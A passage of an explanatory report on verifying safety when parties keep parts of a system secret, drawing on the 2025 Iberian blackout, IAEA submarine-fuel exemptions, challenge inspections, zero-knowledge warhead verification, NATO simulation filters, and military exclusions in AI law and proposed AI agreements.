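Relays of this kind played a large part in the blackout of 28 April 2025, when more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The problem involved *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work but affects the voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage.

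In the half hour before the blackout, power flows across Europe began to oscillate. Operators in Spain connected 11 more transmission lines and reduced exports to France. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) explains that the extra lines reduced the oscillations but raised voltages that were already high. Then large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules tied the reactive power these plants absorbed to their output, so the plants absorbed less of it as the voltage was rising.

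At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European transmission operators, lists further losses of 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW from 12:33:17. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed up the voltage at the others. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current links to France and Morocco had disconnected.

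Just before the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its high side was 417.9 kilovolts (kV), within the European limit of 420 kV. But *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) explains that the relay measured the low side, where the transformer's fixed setting made the voltage proportionally higher. The transmission voltage was too coarse an abstraction because it grouped states in which the plant was about to disconnect with states in which it was safe.

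Other hidden details made things worse. Some plants had set their relays to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some relays tripped without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Operators could not see or control most rooftop solar systems, many of which switched themselves off as the voltage rose. Even afterward, the expert panel's static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of the 16 to 17 kV rise at Granada.

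Albustami and Taha propose software that searches for such cascades in advance. For each possible event, such as the loss of a plant, it calculates an upper limit on the voltage at every relay and certifies the plants whose relays stay clear of their trip points. In simulations of 185 events on four test grids, it certified 122 events as safe, and none of them caused another plant to trip within the one-second window. With a small error in the voltage measurements, it could certify only 110. But in a longer test, one event certified as safe for two seconds tripped all four plants less than a second after that period ended.

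The software doesn't certify a plant if a relay's settings are unknown, and it certifies an event only if it can certify every plant that the event leaves connected. One plant with secret settings therefore blocks certification of every event except those that disconnect that plant. The results for the other plants also assume that the secret one doesn't trip, so they aren't sound by themselves. A relay that is missing from the database doesn't block certification, because the software never checks it. An owner who omitted a plant would therefore get more approvals than one who disclosed that its settings were secret, but those approvals would be less reliable.

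### Asking for the data afterwards

EU law gave ENTSO-E's expert panel a mandate to collect data on the blackout. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E told the Spanish government that generating and distribution companies were reluctant to share their data (*Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout*, 2025). The companies cited their duty of confidentiality, and ENTSO-E promised to keep the data strictly confidential. The lobby group Eurelectric, in turn, accused the transmission operators of not sharing their own data, according to Rinaldi's *Data access on Spanish blackout is lacking, electricity lobby group finds* (2025).

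ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that the panel investigating the blackout in Spain and Portugal received Portuguese and French data on time, but never received some of the Spanish data. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not find out why certain plants had tripped before the blackout, because there were no usable fault recordings. The plants' owners all gave that reason for not supplying any. It may well be true, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a recording was never made or is being withheld. The panel also warned that its list of events might be incomplete, since some occurred in parts of the grid that the transmission operator could not fully observe.

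Kritzinger (2026), in *Modern system, modern rules*, adds that the panel did not fully work out which electronic devices had interacted to cause the oscillations. Devices can interact this way without being faulty, so testing each one for defects might not reveal which ones were involved.

The panel recommended a permanent data-sharing system, so that investigators would not have to negotiate legal terms after each accident, and wanted companies to be able to deliver standard records within 24 hours. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, lists unrestricted access to evidence and clear rules for sensitive information as prerequisites. Rival states would have to settle these terms before they relied on a shared model, because after an accident the owner of a hidden naval base would have a strong incentive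 to claim that its recorder had been switched off.

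## What arms control, allied simulations and AI law show about military exclusions

Arms control negotiators usually settle what inspectors may see before the first inspection, because they expect each side to hide things. Some of their agreements have lasted for decades while whole military programmes stayed hidden. Inspectors can count the objects a state has declared even if most of the details are hidden, but it is far harder to show that nothing else exists or that a whole system will behave safely.

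### Submarine fuel outside the accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium to make them. Its model agreement, a document called INFCIRC/153, treats this mainly as bookkeeping. Each country divides its nuclear industry into *material balance areas*, and for each area the inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

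If a fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200, ships 150 and ends with 1,047, then 3 kg are unaccounted for. Inspectors formally report that figure with its margin of error. They may ask only for the minimum information they need to calculate it, and if a state considers a design particularly sensitive, they can study it on the state's premises and leave it there. At reactors, inspectors count fuel assemblies going in and coming out, and rely on seals and cameras in between (*Nu Tools*, 2021).

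This kind of bookkeeping works well with a hidden interior, because only the stocks and the flows across the boundary matter. But it covers only what the state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside facilities they had been checking for years. *Nu Tools* also mentions documented cases of research reactor misuse that the IAEA did not detect.

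The treaty behind these inspections, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), prohibits nuclear weapons but not other military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 therefore lets a state withdraw material from inspection while using it for such purposes. The state must tell the IAEA about the activity, promise not to make weapons with the material, and keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA's consent covers timing, procedures and reporting, but may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

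This is coarse-graining, since the inspectors get the total amount and composition of the uranium instead of the details of what the navy does. Suppose a state withdraws 500 kg of uranium that is 93 per cent uranium-235, the fissile isotope. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb might take 25 kg of uranium-235 at this enrichment, so the withdrawn fuel would be enough for about 18 bombs. The inspectors know how much uranium is missing from their accounts but have no routine way to check whether it is still in the submarine.

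The drafters wanted the exemption to be easy to use. According to Mayhew (2023), in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, the IAEA's director general proposed requiring its board to approve each arrangement. The committee negotiating the text refused, partly because it didn't want any country to be able to block a use the treaty allowed. Mayhew adds that no state had ever made such an arrangement, so nobody knew quite what one would contain.

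### AUKUS and South Korea

Australia may be the first country to test the exemption for submarine fuel. Under AUKUS, a pact announced in 2021, Britain and the United States are helping it acquire nuclear-powered submarines. An analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment (2021) called the exemption a loophole. Its author was not seriously worried that Australia would misuse the fuel, but feared the precedent for other countries.

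The submarines' design provides some of the assurance that inspectors can't. *Charting the Course* (Darwish, 2024) explains that Australia will import its reactors as complete welded units, from which it would be extremely difficult to remove the fuel. A paper from VCDNP (2021), a research centre in Vienna, describes submarines without refuelling hatches, so removing the fuel would mean cutting into the hull and rebuilding much of the vessel. The supplier would take the fuel back after about 30 years. The welded hull works much like a circuit breaker on a defence site's cable, because it limits what the owner can do, whatever the owner intends. It also makes cheating slow, so other countries might notice that a submarine had stopped going to sea.

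In *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors*, Cogswell and Huber (2021) propose a way to check a submarine's reactor without going on board. Even when the reactor is off, its used fuel gives off antineutrinos, particles that pass straight through the hull. Cogswell and Huber calculate that a detector of around 100 kg, placed near the submarine between patrols, could confirm that the core was still there. Detecting a change in the core's enrichment would take one of around 10 tons.

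Australia's talks with the IAEA have been slow. In *Agenda item 11* (2026), their June statement to the IAEA's board, the AUKUS partners said Australia was still discussing its arrangement with the agency, including how to draw the material balance area. A three-way agreement that entered into force in January 2025 bars nuclear material from reaching Australia until those talks finish, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna.

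The partners promise that the IAEA will be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, has not misused declared facilities, and has no undeclared material or activities. Inspectors can confirm the first largely from material accounts that record the submarines as a known quantity. The third covers the whole country, and a secret enrichment plant would not appear in any material balance, so inspectors also need to visit places that Australia has not declared. The partners report that the IAEA has already made such visits and collected environmental samples.

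China objects that the exclusion is being negotiated in private. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, replied in September 2026 in its *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* that the IAEA has the authority to negotiate confidentially with its members and that the finished arrangement will go to the board "for appropriate action". The reply leaves open what the board could do if it disliked the arrangement.

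A second country, South Korea, has asked for the exemption. It formally began the process in September, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). At a board meeting on 18 November, China's ambassador said that all member states should decide how to monitor the Korean fuel, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026). The United States answered that the IAEA can negotiate this by itself. Nobody has settled who will supply South Korea's fuel, so it is too early to assume that welded foreign reactors will provide the same assurance there.

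Parties to a shared world model would face the same dispute if they waited until someone wanted to hide a domain before deciding whether the verifier alone may accept an exclusion or every party has to agree. Giving every party a veto would let a rival block an exclusion for political reasons. If the verifier decides in confidence, the other parties have to rely on a certificate whose terms they haven't seen.

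### Inspecting a site with the covers on

The IAEA responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and look for activities that a state hasn't declared. This brings them closer to military and commercial secrets, so a state may ask for *managed access*, in which it hides the sensitive parts of a site. Under Article 7 of the model protocol, a state may do this to protect commercial secrets, to keep the site secure, or to stop knowledge useful for making weapons from spreading. Inspectors must still be able to obtain "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is going on at the site. The American version also excludes activities of direct national security significance. The United States could insist on this because, as a recognised nuclear power, it had no obligation to accept inspections.

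The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules for a *challenge inspection*, which one member can demand at any site in another. The host may put away papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals are present, so that a company's other ingredients stay secret. It may also let the inspectors choose some buildings to enter instead of showing them every one. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

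How much the inspectors can conclude depends on the question. Suppose a site has 20 similar buildings and a neighbour suspects that one of them, which it can't identify, contains a nerve agent plant. If the inspectors enter five buildings of their choice, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding it. If they find nothing, a neighbour who thought a plant was 50 per cent likely should lower that estimate only to 43 per cent (0.375 out of 0.875). But if the question is whether a particular tank contains the declared solvent, the inspectors can answer it with a single sample, without entering the other 19 buildings.

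Inspectors can still draw a strong conclusion about a covered object when something about it limits what it could be. If they suspect a production line that needs a room ten metres long, they can rule out a shrouded box the size of a refrigerator without looking inside. They can't do the same with a shrouded computer, because a small machine might store canteen menus or control a missile battery, and its size and power supply reveal very little about which.

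The convention's managed access rules have had little real-world testing. In its first 25 years, from 1997 to 2022, no member requested a challenge inspection. A procedure for resolving suspicions about a hidden domain may be of limited use if requesting it amounts to a public accusation.

### Counting warheads without seeing them

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided most of these problems by counting large objects. They agreed to limit missiles and bombers, which satellites and inspectors could see, and used these counts to measure each side's ability to strike. Under New START, the last treaty in this series, inspectors could also look at the front of an opened missile and count the warheads, each of which stayed under its own cover. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, which kept the rule simple but made the total inaccurate.

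*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the last data exchanges showed 2,893 deployed warheads in the two countries together, but that the treaty neither limited nor counted tactical weapons, retired warheads or strategic warheads in storage. The treaty could be verified despite these exclusions because a warhead in a bunker doesn't change the number of warheads on a missile. It expired in February 2026.

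Under a treaty to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each object was a real warhead, since the owner could hand over empty casings. They would have to do this without learning anything about the warhead's design. Engineers first tried *information barriers*, machines that make a detailed measurement but display only a green or red light. But the owner worries that the machine is storing secrets, and the inspector worries that it is rigged to turn green. Neither can easily check, because modern chips have millions of parts too small to X-ray.

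Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a way to avoid measuring the secret at all. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the principle with marbles. Suppose an owner claims that two cups hold the same number of marbles but won't reveal the number, which is 60. The owner privately puts 40 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. The result was known in advance, so the inspector learns only that the cups match.

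If the second cup really holds 50 marbles, the owner can prepare buckets of 40 and 50 and hope that each cup goes into the right bucket. Half the time, the inspector will swap the cups and find 110 marbles in one bucket and 90 in the other. Over five rounds with fresh buckets, the owner has a one in 32 chance of escaping detection, which agrees with the confidence of about 95 per cent in a presentation by Glaser and Goldston (2015).

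For warheads, the marbles are tiny bubbles that neutrons produce in tubes of gel. The owner fires neutrons through a reference warhead in private and records how many bubbles appear in each tube behind it. The owner then preloads new tubes with the complement of those counts, so tubes behind dense parts start with more bubbles. If the next warhead is identical, every tube ends with the count that an unobstructed beam would have produced.

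The inspector must also be unable to learn about the warhead from random variation in the counts. If 700 of a tube's 1,200 bubbles came from the inspection and the owner added exactly 500, repeated counts would typically stray from 1,200 by about √700, or 26, and an inspector could infer the 700 from that. The owner therefore makes the preload with neutrons too, so that it also varies randomly. Every tube's count then typically strays by about √1,200, or 35, whatever the warhead looks like.

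### The experiment and its limits

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on arrangements of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood, with seven tubes in a row behind the cubes. The team exposed each arrangement ten times and added up the bubbles in each tube. The expected total was 1,191 per tube. The team then scored each arrangement by the squared differences between the actual and expected totals, adjusted for random error. A genuine object should score about 7.

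| Object under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine object scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | below 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube added | 133 | below 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | about 3 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The genuine object gave a flat result, and three of the four fakes were unmistakable. The fourth was less clear, and the researchers recommend a stricter test or more repetitions for differences of that size. They tested at only one angle and one neutron energy, and used no nuclear material.

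They also worked out how well a cheating owner could do. Suppose the owner presents ten objects, of which only the reference is real, and prepares nine preloads for the fakes and one for the reference. The trick works if the inspector happens to pair the one genuine preload with the reference, which has a chance of 1 in 10. Otherwise the measurements may still miss the mismatch, say one time in ten. The total chance of escape is

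1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 0.19.

After three independent rounds it falls below 1 per cent.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the original proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They point out that the method shows only that objects match, so without a trusted reference, they might all be identical empty containers. The designers suggest taking the reference from a missile on active duty, where a state is unlikely to keep a dummy, but someone then has to guard it between inspections. Zero-knowledge proofs about software have the same weakness, because an owner can prove things about a committed model that doesn't match the real site.

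A failed test can reveal an honest owner's secrets. If the warhead is slightly out of line, its edges show up in the bubbles. If the neutron source never switches on, the inspector sees the whole preload, which is the complement of the secret picture. Marleau and colleagues also expect each measurement to take tens of minutes to hours, so the many repetitions that cryptographers rely on aren't realistic. Other countries would also want to know that the owner and the inspector hadn't faked the result together, which a two-party zero-knowledge exchange isn't designed to show.

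Kowitt and colleagues have since built an information barrier without any digital parts. It has about 500 ordinary components, each around a centimetre across, and the raw signal from the warhead passes through only 15 of them. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive within two agreed intervals, which correspond to energies that particular isotopes absorb, and shows the total on a row of lights. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam stops the inspector from working backwards from the counts. In tests, plates of highly enriched uranium matched each other but not plates of depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The researchers leave open how to rule out a doctored component or tampering with the detector and cables.

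These methods establish that one motionless object is like another, but an inspector doesn't learn from them when the warhead would be used. A safety proof for an AI may depend on that information, because whether a launch near a border is safe depends on how the neighbour's forces react.

### Downgraded models in joint exercises

Allies have a milder version of the problem. NATO countries train together by connecting their flight, ship and air defence simulators, and each country has weapons whose true performance it won't share with all the others. The NATO research task group MSG-080 worked on this under the title "Security in Collective Mission Simulation". Engineers can give the joint exercise a model with generic or altered figures in place of secret ones, or put a filter between networks to remove whatever the other side isn't cleared to receive.

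Both remedies make the simulation less accurate, and the direction of the error matters. Suppose a radar can detect an aircraft at 200 km, but its owner gives the exercise a figure of 150 km. Allied crews who practise against it may wrongly learn that it can't detect them at 170 km, which could get them killed if they met similar equipment in a war. If the owner instead gives a figure of 250 km, the crews will be careful enough, but commanders who rely on the radar for early warning will expect it to detect aircraft 50 km farther away than it can.

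A verifier would have the same difficulty. To prove that an aircraft stays undetected, it needs a figure at least as high as the radar's true range, but to prove that the radar will give warning, it needs one no higher. No single false figure is sound for both. An interval that contains the true range, such as 150 to 250 km, is sound for both, but the verifier then can't certify either claim for an aircraft at 200 km. An owner who downgrades a model for secrecy therefore has to know which claims others will use it to prove.

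Filters can also reveal what they are meant to hide or create contradictions. If a filter removes a secret jamming aircraft from an ally's view of a simulated battle but leaves the jamming's effect on the ally's radar, the ally sees the radar fail for no visible reason and can guess what is missing. If the filter removes the jamming as well, the two countries' simulations no longer match, and a missile that misses in one may hit in the other. Officers can sort out such contradictions in the discussion after an exercise, but a proof checker can't, because a model that contains a contradiction can be used to prove anything.

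### Blurred squares on a map

Hiding something carelessly can reveal more than leaving it visible. In 2018 Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists noticed that Yandex, a Russian internet company, had blurred military sites in its satellite maps of Israel and Turkey but left the rest of both countries sharp. He searched for the blurred patches and listed more than 300 places, including airfields, bunkers and some buildings that would otherwise have attracted no attention. Each blur showed the site's exact position and rough outline, and anyone could look up the same spot in another company's images.

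American companies dealt with Israel differently at the time. A US law limited the resolution of their commercial satellite images of the whole country, so no single base stood out. The limit also made their images of ordinary Israeli fields and streets less sharp for everyone who used them.

The choice is the same in a shared model. If every substation on a grid publishes hourly readings except one, which gives a range of 0 to 150 MW, that substation stands out like a blurred square in an image. The owner could hide which substation is sensitive by giving ten of them the same range. But the verifier would then have to allow for 1,500 MW of demand on a grid with 1,000 MW of supply, and couldn't approve anything. Adding the limit of 950 MW on total demand would again allow exports of 50 MW. It wouldn't help prove that a particular power line stays within its own limit, because the verifier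 still couldn't tell where the demand might appear.

Like a blurred square, a shroud used in managed access shows where something is hidden, but only a few inspectors see it, and they have a duty of confidentiality. In a shared model, everyone with read access would see where information had been hidden.

### Exclusions in AI law

Legislators have so far left military AI almost entirely out of general AI law. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. If the same system is also used for something else, such as policing or running a hospital, the Act applies to that use. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature the same year, excludes national defence. It also doesn't require its parties to apply it to activities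 that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

Such exclusions work because most of the duties in these laws concern one system at a time. A company that sells software to screen job applicants has to assess the software's risks and keep records, and it can do both without knowing what the defence ministry has bought. The exclusions do leave the public less protected, since no regulator under the AI Act will examine a faulty military system.

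The AI Act exempts military systems based on their purpose, but exempt and civilian systems can affect the same infrastructure. Suppose one AI dispatches a country's electricity and another decides when a defence site charges its batteries. The first is civilian and the second is exempt, yet both act on the same grid. A regulator could inspect every document about the first and still not know whether the two together might cause a blackout. A shared model that copied the Act's wording would have the same gap.

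### Proposed agreements on AI

Researchers who plan for international agreements on AI take military secrecy more seriously, because they expect governments to be the ones who cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a sophisticated, well-resourced state as the main threat. It focuses on frontier general-purpose systems and mentions autonomous weapons only as another possible subject for coordination.

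*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes military limits among the rules states might want to verify. Much as in nuclear inspections, verifiers would check both that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. These checks would cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which leaves smaller activities private.

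Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check declared uses while protecting secrets. A device attached to the cables between chips could compare the traffic with what the owner has declared, or a power meter could show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. Mutually trusted computers would analyse the data and keep it confidential. They caution that much of this technology doesn't exist yet and that states could probably get round it until there is substantial progress. Whistleblowers and interviews need less preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They are probably least useful in a classified military programme, which admits few outsiders and punishes leaks.

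A government might well ask for an equivalent of paragraph 14 and withdraw some chips for classified work, telling the others only how many. If the agreement limits the size of training runs, the others can work out what this costs them. Suppose a state withdraws 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Together they could perform at most

10^4 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations a second,

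so a training run of 10^26 operations would take them at least 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The other parties could decide whether they can live with that, or demand a smaller exemption. They would also need to be confident that the state had no further chips, which is the harder half of the problem again.

However, computing power may not be a good measure of military danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for verification by several parties, with agreements that protect sensitive system components, and for infrastructure to monitor the computing used in military AI. It proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that computing power is more closely correlated with specific risks in military systems than in AI generally. Even if this is true on average, a limit on computing is little guide to how dangerous any single system is. For example,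 the software that decides when a warning network goes on alert might run on a single chip that its owner reports truthfully in every count.
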